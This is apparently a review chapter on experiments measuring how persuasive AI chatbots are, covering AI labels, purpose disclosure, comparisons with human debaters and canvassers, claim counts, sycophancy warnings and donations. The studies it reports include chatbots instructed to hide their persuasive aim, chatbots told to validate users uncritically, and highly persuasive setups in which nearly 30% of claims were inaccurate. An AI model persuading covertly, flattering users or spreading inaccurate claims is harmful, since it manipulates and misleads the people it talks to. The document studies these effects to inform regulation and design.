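Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are interacting with an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this kind of disclosure in the week before the rule took effect. Their 1,500 UK participants each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot instructed to argue for the policy with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade them. The researchers chose policies on which chatbots had been fairly persuasive in an earlier experiment, so that they could detect any protective effect of a label.

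One group saw an ordinary chat window. A second group had to spend at least ten seconds on a card that said their conversation partner was an AI, and then saw a banner repeating this throughout the chat. A third group saw the same card with the chatbot's purpose and instructions added. All three groups used the same chatbot, and its server never received information about which group a person was in.

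| What people saw | People | Average shift toward the policy |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 509 | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 points |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 497 | 6.3 points |

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test, because failing to find a difference between the first two groups wouldn't prove that the label had no effect. Before collecting data, they decided that a difference of less than 3.7 points in either direction would be too small to matter. They then tested whether they could rule out a larger one. After adjusting for people's initial attitudes and the policy they discussed, the difference was 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. Equivalence tests use a 90% interval because they combine two one-sided tests at the 5% level. The whole interval is within the 3.7-point limits, so the label probably changed the chatbot's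 effect by no more than about 2 points, or a sixth of its total effect.

Between 98% and 99% of people in every group said afterward that they had talked to an AI, including those who saw no label. Nearly 30% of the unlabeled group even remembered a label that wasn't there. In the notation of the previous section, both groups therefore provide an estimate of Y(AI, AI) but not of Y(AI, human), the outcome when people believe the chatbot is a person. The experiment shows that telling people they are talking to an AI doesn't protect them from persuasion when they already know it, but it leaves open whether that knowledge changes how much they are persuaded.

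Regulators can expect a banner on an obvious chatbot to have little effect on persuasion. For chatbots that pose as people, the more relevant evidence is the experiment by Ballot and colleagues, in which the disguise may have made the chatbot more persuasive. Labels could also be more informative on social media, where the author is less obvious. When Gallegos and colleagues didn't identify the author, 39% of readers assumed a human had written the message, 31% assumed an AI had, and the rest weren't sure. Even then, adding the AI label changed the average shift by only 0.1 points.

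### Disclosing the purpose

The card that described the chatbot's purpose had a much larger effect. It listed the policy the chatbot would argue for, a quotation from the chatbot's instructions and the warning "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." Compared with the AI label alone, this card reduced the shift in opinion by 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3).

Only 79% of people in this group later recalled the disclosure, so the effect on people who took it in was probably larger. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated this larger effect by dividing the difference between the groups by the difference in the share of people who recalled the disclosure. An unadjusted difference of 6.66 points divided by 0.777 gives about 8.6 points. This assumes that the card had no effect on people who didn't remember it.

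The disclosure seems to have worked by making people argue back. Those who saw it scored higher on persuasion knowledge and reported looking for flaws in the chatbot's arguments more often. In the chats, 15.5% of them used phrases such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", about twice the share in the other groups. They wrote slightly more messages than the unlabeled group, rather than cutting the conversation short. They also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and supported stronger penalties for it.

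Some of the effect may come from the card telling people that the chatbot had instructions not to reveal its aim. An honest campaign would have no such instructions to disclose, and the experiment can't separate the effect of disclosing them from the effect of stating the purpose. Some people may also have reported a smaller change of mind because they didn't want to look easily led after such a warning. Still, people who could see the chatbot's instructions moved 6 points toward the policy, so about half of the persuasive effect remained after disclosure.

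Information about a chatbot's political bias can also make people resist it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) describes a study of 2,144 Americans who held one of six economic misconceptions, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to correct the misconception in a conversation. Beforehand, some people read that ChatGPT's training data favored the party they opposed, so Democrats read about a conservative slant and Republicans about a liberal one. A stronger version of this message added facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

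Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder partisan warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, 28% less than with no warning. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than a general notice that AI can be biased. As in the UK experiment, people who saw the stronger warning wrote and argued more. All participants knew they were talking to ChatGPT, so the warning's effect came from the information about its partisan bias.

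Disclosing a motive may not always work. According to *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), standard transparency measures did little to stop chatbots from steering shoppers toward sponsored products.

### When an AI label lowers belief or ratings

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found a clearer negative effect of AI labels in two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK. In the first, labeling a headline AI-generated lowered people's ratings of its accuracy and their willingness to share it by a combined average of 2.7 percentage points. This happened with both true and false headlines, even when a human had written them. Labeling a headline "false" had an effect more than three times as large.

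The second experiment tested what people thought the label meant. The label's effect disappeared when the researchers explained that AI had only polished a journalist's text, or had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. The effect remained when they gave no explanation, or said that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. People seem to assume that "AI-generated" means no human was involved, so they partly take the label as a sign that nobody supervised the work.

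The messages in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues gave readers reasons, which are no weaker because a machine wrote them. A headline gives readers little to judge besides its plausibility and its source, which may be why the label mattered more for headlines. It should matter even more when the content is itself the evidence, since a photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if someone took it there. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, a label on an AI-generated image reduced belief in the post's main claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations.

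People can also think less of a message without changing their view of what it recommends. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, had a representative sample of 3,861 British adults read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. For half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. This half rated the article less accurate, by 4% of the length of the scale, and were less interested in learning more about the policy, but their support for it didn't differ significantly from that of the other half. Because everyone read the article and gave their opinion only afterward, we don't know whether it persuaded anybody, and so whether there was any persuasion for the label to reduce.

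Karinshak, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Working with AI to persuade*, showed 1,496 Americans a message in favor of COVID-19 vaccination, written by either GPT-3, an early language model, or the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The message was labeled as coming from the CDC, a doctor or an AI, or had no label. People rated the arguments in GPT-3's messages 3.93 on a five-point scale when there was no label and 3.60 when the label said AI. Ratings of the messages' effectiveness fell by the same amount.

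Karinshak and colleagues report that attitudes toward vaccination were similar under every label. But for GPT-3's messages, the average attitude score on a nine-point scale was 2.80 with no label and 2.38 with the AI label. With around 190 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about zero to 0.9, or 11% of the scale's length. The researchers didn't measure attitudes before the message. In their previous experiment, vaccinated and unvaccinated people were 3 to 4 points apart, so people's prior opinions could easily have hidden an effect of the label.

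Some reports that an AI label makes a message less persuasive concern people's opinion of the message more than its effect on them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes a study in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI, especially compared with a human expert. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes research by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, and strong arguments only partly offset this.

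Much of the evidence that AI labels weaken a message comes from messages about health. This fits poorly with the prediction that people would respond relatively well to a machine label on questions of fact. How much people have at stake may matter more than whether the question is factual. Testing this would require one experiment that uses the same labels on health and other topics.

### Warning people about a flattering chatbot

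Warnings can also lower people's opinion of a chatbot without clearly reducing its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,800 people and analyzed data from 2,610. Participants discussed a conflict in their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behavior as justified.

One group saw no label, and another saw a banner that said only that the chatbot was an AI. A third group's banner warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth group's added that this harms people's relationships and well-being. The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The table shows the effect sizes (d) of the two warnings compared with no label.

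| Outcome | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one had been in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Intention to repair the relationship | 0.06 | −0.01 |

The first three effects were statistically significant and the last two weren't. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but not its influence on them. The evidence for this is weaker than the title suggests. The effects on people's belief that they were right only just missed significance, and they were almost as large as the effects on perceived objectivity, which were barely significant themselves. The intervals for that belief extend to −0.19 and −0.20, past the 0.15 that the researchers had set as the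 smallest effect worth caring about, so the warnings may have had a small but useful effect.

The result for repairing the relationship is more certain, at least for the strongest warning, where the interval rules out an improvement of more than 0.09. But every participant talked to the flattering version, so the experiment couldn't measure how much influence there was for a warning to remove.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* found a similar pattern in two experiments with 1,223 people. A warning beforehand lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but didn't significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article on their reasoning, whereas correcting the article's claims did.

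A warning that a chatbot "may" flatter its users may have less effect than a card disclosing the chatbot's purpose, because the warning is harder to use. People who saw the card knew which position the chatbot would defend, and so which arguments to question. People who read a warning about flattery still have to work out which parts of the chatbot's reassurance to ignore, and they may not want to.

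### Designing a label test

Before choosing how to introduce its shingles chatbot, the health department could test one written message on four groups, changing only the label. If the chatbot drafts the message and the nurses revise and approve it, the department can truthfully tell one group that AI wrote it and a nurse reviewed it, and tell another that it is advice from the department's nurses. A third group could see no label, and a fourth could read that the department wants to encourage vaccination and has told the chatbot to do so.

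Before and after residents read the text, the department should ask how likely they are to get the vaccine. At the end, it should ask who they think wrote the text. If nearly everyone in the unlabeled group already assumes a chatbot did, an AI label will probably add little, and comparing the AI label with the nurses' label is more informative.

The main analysis should include people who didn't believe their label, because removing them from only one group can create a false difference or exaggerate a real one. The department can estimate the effect of the belief separately. Suppose 90% of residents who see the nurses' label think a nurse wrote the message, compared with 30% of those who see the AI label, and the nurses' label moves people 3 points further on average. Dividing 3 by 0.6, the difference between those two shares, gives an effect of 5 points among people whose belief the label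 changed, if the label had no other effect.

The department also needs to decide in advance the largest difference it can ignore. If that is 3 points, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, it needs about 760 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that the effects of two equally persuasive labels differ by less than 3 points.

If only some messages on its website carry an AI label, the department should test labeled and unlabeled messages together, because the labels could affect how people judge the unlabeled ones. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* cites research in which credibility warnings on some items made items without warnings more believable, although Altay and Gilardi found no such effect with AI labels.

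To measure the effect of the chatbot itself, the department should count everyone it invites, including those who see the label and leave. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two rounds of conversation, so their results can't show how many people would have refused to start. Suppose a conversation moves people 12 points with or without a label, but the label cuts the share of residents who start one from 50% to 40%. The average effect per invited resident would then fall from 6 points to 4.8.

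## Why chatbots out-persuade people

Chatbots have out-persuaded people, including experts, even though labeling a message as AI-written rarely makes it more persuasive. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, nobody told participants whether they were talking to a human or a machine, so a label can't explain the machine's lead. Comparing what chatbots and people write is more useful than looking at labels for predicting when a chatbot will be more persuasive.

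### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

In three of the experiments, 4,055 people held about 16,000 conversations. They rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic. The AI persuaders were leading models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to persuade by providing information.

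The human persuaders ranged from random online workers to elite debaters. One group were the top performers in a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the policies that everyone argued about. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. Everyone except the random online workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved them.

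| Persuaders | People | Pay and preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour, 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 an hour, 8 more paid hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

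Each lead has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The AI's 4.6-point lead over the debaters is based on its average across all three experiments. In the experiment the debaters took part in, the AI led by 6.0 points.

The coaching tool let debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their past conversations had persuaded the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), which could be chance.

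Even the best individual persuaders did not appear to outperform the AI. The best human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI. This estimate pulls unusual results toward the group average, but the conclusion was the same without that adjustment. Three persuaders then scored significantly above the AI, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance if every persuader had been exactly as good as the AI.

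### Slowing the chatbot down

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI sent 294 words almost instantly. To measure the effect of length and speed, Hackenburg and colleagues tested a restricted AI that wrote about 55 words per message and waited about 92 seconds before sending it. The restricted AI moved people 4.2 points less than the unrestricted AI and about as much as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

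Length and speed therefore seem to account for the AI's lead over the best humans in the study, but not for all of its lead over ordinary people. The restricted AI was about as persuasive as debaters who moved opinions by 9.7 points, while random laypeople moved them by only 4.7.

The restriction changed more than the amount of information. On 100-point scales, people rated the restricted AI's arguments about 12 points weaker and said they learned about 12 points less. They felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less, by 6 to 7 points each, and rated the restricted AI 7.5 points more humanlike. If some people deferred to the unrestricted AI because they recognized it as a machine, the restriction would have reduced that advantage too. The label experiments give little reason to think such an advantage is large, but this experiment can't rule out a large one.

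The human persuaders couldn't paste text or type while they waited for a reply. A nurse who answers patients online can paste explanations that colleagues have checked, so the gap between the health department's nurses and its shingles chatbot might be smaller than the gap in these experiments. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, unlike a resident's own doctor.

### Counting claims

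Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI out-persuades people because it can fit more checkable claims into a conversation. These are specific statements of fact, such as how much a policy cost in another country. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the restricted AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in how much each group persuaded people.

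When the researchers held the number of claims constant, little difference in persuasiveness remained between humans and AI. Humans were 0.9 points less persuasive than AI (interval −3.0 to 1.1) when the analysis excluded the restricted AI, and 1.4 points more persuasive (−0.1 to 3.0) when the restricted AI was included.

This pattern fits the claim explanation, but the researchers didn't assign people to hear a particular number of claims. People interested in a topic may ask more questions, and so hear more claims, and may also be more willing to change their minds. More claims also tend to mean more words, although the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words when the same analysis included both.

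The restricted AI and the coached debaters tied, which is also a problem for the idea that only claims matter. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they ended up making between four and five. Cutting the AI's claims from 37 to 12 reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. If persuasion depends on the logarithm of the number of claims, cutting them again to the debaters' level should reduce the effect by about 3.5 more, so the debaters should have lost by about that much. They may have chosen their claims better, or had some other strength that made up for having fewer facts.

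Warmth and storytelling probably don't explain the AI's advantage. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and 6.0 points less persuasive than the AI's.

### Training, instructions and personal data

Comparing chatbots with each other can also show what makes them persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults, across 707 political issues.

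Bigger models were modestly more persuasive. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, probably equal in size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI trained them differently after the initial stage. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several draft replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial model. An organization therefore doesn't need the biggest model to run a persuasive chatbot.

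Instructions also affected how persuasive the chatbots were. Chatbots told to use facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Chatbots told to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, were less persuasive than those given the basic instruction.

Across the sets of instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In the 2026 experiments, the unrestricted AI made 25 more claims than the restricted one. At that rate, it would have been 7.5 points more persuasive, but the actual difference was 4.2 points. Each extra claim may add less when there are already many. Newer models also seem to make more claims. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used the same persuasion prompt with a newer chatbot and counted 2.0 claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the 2025 experiments.

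Tailoring arguments to people's personal data, a common worry about chatbots, made them only slightly more persuasive in the 2025 experiments. Giving chatbots information such as a person's age, politics and reasons for their opinion added 0.4 points on average, and no method of personalization added more than 1 point.

A smaller experiment seemed to show a much larger benefit. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a topic online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew facts such as the participant's age, education and party, the odds that the participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in debates between two people. Without those facts, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

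Those two results don't establish that the personal data caused the difference. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixes a calculation error in the direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without the data. After the correction, the data raised the odds by an estimated 49%, with an interval from 3% lower to 128% higher, so the effect is no longer statistically significant.

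GPT-4 also had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage of these debates. If chatbots out-persuade people mainly by sending a lot of information quickly, we would expect a chatbot with this limit and no personal data to have little advantage over a human.

Chatbots don't seem to need much insight into other people to persuade them. In a persuasion game described in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 succeeded 66% of the time and humans 45%, although o3 tried less often to find out what the other person was thinking.

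### What changes a conspiracy believer's mind

Conspiracy theories are a useful test of whether facts persuade, because many psychologists have assumed that believers ignore contrary evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 believers to describe a theory and their reasons for believing it. A chatbot, GPT-4 Turbo, then argued against those reasons over three rounds. In two experiments, people's confidence in the theory fell by 16.8 and 12.3 points more than in a control group that discussed something else. In a follow-up to the first experiment two months later, the change showed no sign of fading.

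Participants knew they were talking to an AI, so they might have deferred to it as a neutral authority. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested this and other explanations by changing one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| AI informs people instead of trying to persuade them | 11.6 |
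| AI's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| People are told it is a debate | 11.9 |
| People are told the AI will try to change their mind | 9.1 |
| AI uses no facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Removing the facts and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The experiment had a good chance of detecting only differences of 6 points or more, so it could have missed smaller ones. For example, announcing the AI's goal could have reduced the effect by up to 6 points, so the result doesn't contradict Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's finding that disclosure halved a chatbot's effect.

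Without facts, the AI still told people that the theory was false, and it used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling instead. The 3.8-point fall in belief is therefore a rough guide to how far people defer to a chatbot's opinion alone. In a second experiment, a chat about an unrelated subject lowered belief by 1.4 points, so the AI's opinion, stories and appeals together may have lowered it by only 2 or 3 points.

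By contrast, Landes and colleagues found that in moral dilemmas, good reasons added little to a bare recommendation. Their participants had just read about someone else's laptop and probably had no settled view of what to do with it. People who have reasons for a belief may need those reasons answered before they change their minds.

Trust in AI also made some difference. When Costello and colleagues combined three experiments, each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale was associated with a 2.1-point larger effect. But people with fairly low trust (one standard deviation below average) still moved 10.7 points more than the control group. Deference to AI may add to the effect, but most of the effect doesn't seem to depend on trusting AI.

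In the second experiment, a single message written for the individual had most of the effect of a full conversation, lowering belief by 11.8 points compared with 14.6. Conversation had a larger advantage in the 2025 political experiments, where it was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. Those messages didn't respond to a reader's own reasons, which could explain part of the difference.

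### Evidence or a show of authority

People who read a long list of facts may weigh each one as evidence, or they may take the list's length as a sign that the writer knows the subject. The second reaction would be a form of deference, even if nobody had told them the writer was a machine.

*Just the Facts* suggests that chatbots persuade people through evidence rather than volume. Shorter replies cut the number of claims per conversation by a third, from 26.2 to 17.7, and were about as persuasive as the originals, or more so (the interval runs from 1.5 points less persuasive to 6.9 points more). If volume impressed people, the shorter replies should have been less persuasive. When asked what had persuaded them, people whose belief had fallen mostly credited the AI's facts and logic, and far fewer mentioned its expertise or trustworthiness. These answers are weaker evidence than the experiment,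 though, because people don't always know why they changed their minds.

The political experiments do less to rule out authority as an explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with opinion change.

People may still have been weighing the facts, because a false statistic looks like evidence to someone who can't tell that it is false. A resident who reads an invented figure for how often shingles causes lasting pain may reason well from that figure to a bad conclusion. That resident defers to the chatbot on each fact but reasons independently about what follows.

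Researchers could separate the explanations by giving everyone the same number of true claims and varying how relevant the claims are to each person's reasons. If twenty facts about the history of vaccines persuaded people as well as twenty facts that answered their worries, people would be using the number of facts as a cue. Until someone runs that experiment, evidence seems the better explanation for how chatbots change conspiracy beliefs, and the question is open for policy opinions.

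### Claims that people can't check

In the 2026 experiments, participants could barely tell when a persuader was giving them false information. The correlation between a persuader's share of inaccurate claims and participants' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up" was only 0.05. Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

Most claims by chatbots are accurate, but the most persuasive setups tend to produce more errors. In the 2025 experiments, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of claims accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue using facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, chatbots shifted people's views by 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

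The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* describes this as a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy, but the experiments don't show that lying helps. Instructing one model to make up information increased its share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points and didn't make it more persuasive. Chatbots that made more inaccurate claims also showed no sign of being more persuasive, after accounting for the total number of claims. The errors look like a side effect of producing so many factual claims.

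A health department may lose little influence by removing false claims from its chatbot's answers. But it can't rely on residents to spot those claims, so the conversations that nurses check should include the ones residents rated most informative.

### Whose opinions moved, and for how long

The AI was especially good at winning over opponents. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups who talked to human persuaders. The AI's lead was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial support and 3.7 points at the 75th. Part of this difference may arise because people who already support a proposal have less room to increase their support.

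The AI's lead was also larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among those who knew more). The AI led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. None of these comparisons tests the earlier predictions, which were about labels.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. In the 2,782 responses they received, most of the change in opinion had disappeared.

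| Persuader | Effect immediately afterward | Effect after 5 to 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) |

The AI's lead shrank from more than 5 points to 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4). So if a campaign talks to voters in the spring, little of the effect is likely to remain in the autumn, whether it uses people or chatbots.

The follow-up is also relevant to the authority explanation. Petty and Cacioppo's theory implies that if the AI's long messages had merely impressed people, the AI's effect would have faded faster than the humans' effect. At the follow-up, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans'. The human figure is too uncertain to show that the AI's effect faded more slowly, but there is no sign that it faded faster.

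Policy opinions seem to return toward their starting point more than conspiracy beliefs do. In the 2025 political experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, whereas the fall in conspiracy belief lasted two months without a detectable decline. Perhaps people keep hearing new arguments about public policy, while few hear much more about a theory they have stopped believing. Nobody has tested this by following both kinds of belief in the same people.

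### When the lead fades within a conversation

A chatbot's persuasive advantage over people can also shrink during a conversation. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz of ten two-option questions while a persuader argued for the correct answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for successful persuasion. Quiz takers knew that the persuader might be a person or an AI, but not which.

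In a quiz, Claude 3.5 Sonnet persuaded people to choose the answer it argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude's lead was only 3.5 points when arguing for the correct answer, but 10.3 points when arguing for a wrong one. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right, compared with 62% when a human argued for the wrong answer and 55% when Claude did.

The lead also depended on the model. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 beat the earlier group of human persuaders when arguing for wrong answers, but had no clear lead when arguing for correct ones. People in this comparison already followed correct advice about 90% of the time, so a better persuader had little room to improve on that.

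Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's advantage comes partly from using words such as "absolutely" and "definitely". This probably doesn't explain why chatbots in general out-persuade people, because the AI in the 2026 political experiments used fewer such words than the human persuaders and was still more persuasive.

On the first question, Claude was about 13 points ahead of the humans. Its success then fell by about 1 point per question, which leaves a lead of about 4 points by the tenth. DeepSeek's success fell at a similar rate, while the humans' didn't change. The decline came mainly from questions where the chatbots argued for the wrong answer.

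People sometimes stayed at least 80% confident in the correct answer while Claude argued against it, which suggests that they had recognized its argument as misleading. After such a question, Claude's success rate dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. When people had the same experience with a human persuader, the human's success rate barely changed, from 60.0% to 59.1%. Claude's drop looks like the loss of confidence that Dietvorst and colleagues saw after people watched a model make mistakes.

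Claude still ended up about as persuasive as the humans, though. Dietvorst's participants often switched to a worse forecaster, while the quiz takers seem only to have stopped giving the machine extra influence. Mistakes may not be the only reason. An automated rating found much more repetitive phrasing in the chatbots' messages than in the humans', so people may have grown tired of the style or begun to recognize it as a sales technique. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers didn't randomly decide who would see through a false argument.

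People can react to mistakes only if they notice them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with a series of five conversations about reasoning problems. Some people talked to a helpful chatbot, which had argued only for correct answers, and others to an unhelpful one, which had argued only for wrong answers. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, the helpful chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. When they didn't learn the right answer, the unhelpful chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%.

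In another of their experiments, where everyone got feedback, chatbots persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. A good record helped the chatbots more than it helped the humans. So feedback can increase a chatbot's lead if the chatbot is usually right.

The quiz's one-point decline per question therefore can't be assumed to hold for every chatbot that people use repeatedly. Quiz takers sometimes knew the answer and could tell when the chatbot said something false. People who ask about a vaccine's side effects or what a ballot measure will cost usually can't, so a chatbot that is often wrong may keep persuading them.

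## Whether people who prefer the machine also act on what it says

People can trust a chatbot more than a person and still do the same thing after talking to either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered 423 people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and some did not discuss it.

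People rated ChatGPT much more favorably than the human advisers, but the donations didn't clearly differ. ChatGPT's trustworthiness averaged 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.35 for the humans (d = 0.92), and the gaps for how rational and how convincing it seemed were about as large. People also found it more sycophantic (d = 0.63).

| Discussed the donation with | People | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
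|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 144 | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Another participant | 150 | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| No one | 129 | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

The experiment can't rule out fairly large effects. The published test results imply that people who talked to ChatGPT gave between £10 less and £1 more than people who got no advice. With groups this size, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about £8, more than a quarter of what people gave without advice.

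The comparison between ChatGPT and the human advisers is more precise, because Maier and colleagues asked people in both groups before the chat how much they planned to give. The planned amount accounted for about 69% of the variation in final donations. After adjusting for it, the researchers could probably have detected a gap of £4 or £5 between the two groups, but they found no clear difference.

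### An adviser with nothing to promote

The researchers told ChatGPT to discuss the decision, not to try to raise or lower the donation. It named an amount in 64% of conversations and the human advisers in 33%, but the average amounts were almost the same (£36.70 and £35.90). When the researchers asked the same model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation it seems to have adapted to what people already wanted, and it affirmed their plans in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for the human advisers.

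Greater trust can't change behavior much when the advice is close to what people would have done anyway. Suppose someone plans to give £28 and hears a suggestion of £37. If they put a weight of 0.45 on the advice, the figure for advice labeled as coming from an algorithm in the weight-guessing experiment, they would give about £32.05. With a weight of 0.30, the figure for advice labeled as coming from a person, they would give about £30.70. The difference of £1.35 is far too small for the donation experiment to detect, so people may have given ChatGPT's suggestions extra weight without it showing in the donations.

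People can also change their minds without changing the average. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. They first indicated which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot that had no side to promote. The chatbot made 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, people with opposite leanings who used the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

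In the lottery experiment, generous people may also have given a little less than they planned, and stingy people a little more. But final donations were so close to people's plans that this effect can't have been large.

### A charity, a fund and a book

In other experiments, researchers gave the chatbot a goal, and people's behavior changed a lot. After their three experiments on policy opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a fourth in which 2,888 people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to raise donations by explaining what they achieve. Others talked to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. A control group talked to an AI about something else.

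The chatbot raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus (95% confidence interval 16.6 to 26.0), or about 21 pence per person. The canvassers raised them by 6.6 points (1.5 to 11.6). The share of people who gave something was 6 points higher with the chatbot than with the canvassers, and those who gave also gave more. People rated the chatbot's arguments and empathy higher too, so here the persuader with the higher ratings also had the larger effect on behavior. When the researchers gave people another £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the chatbot nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

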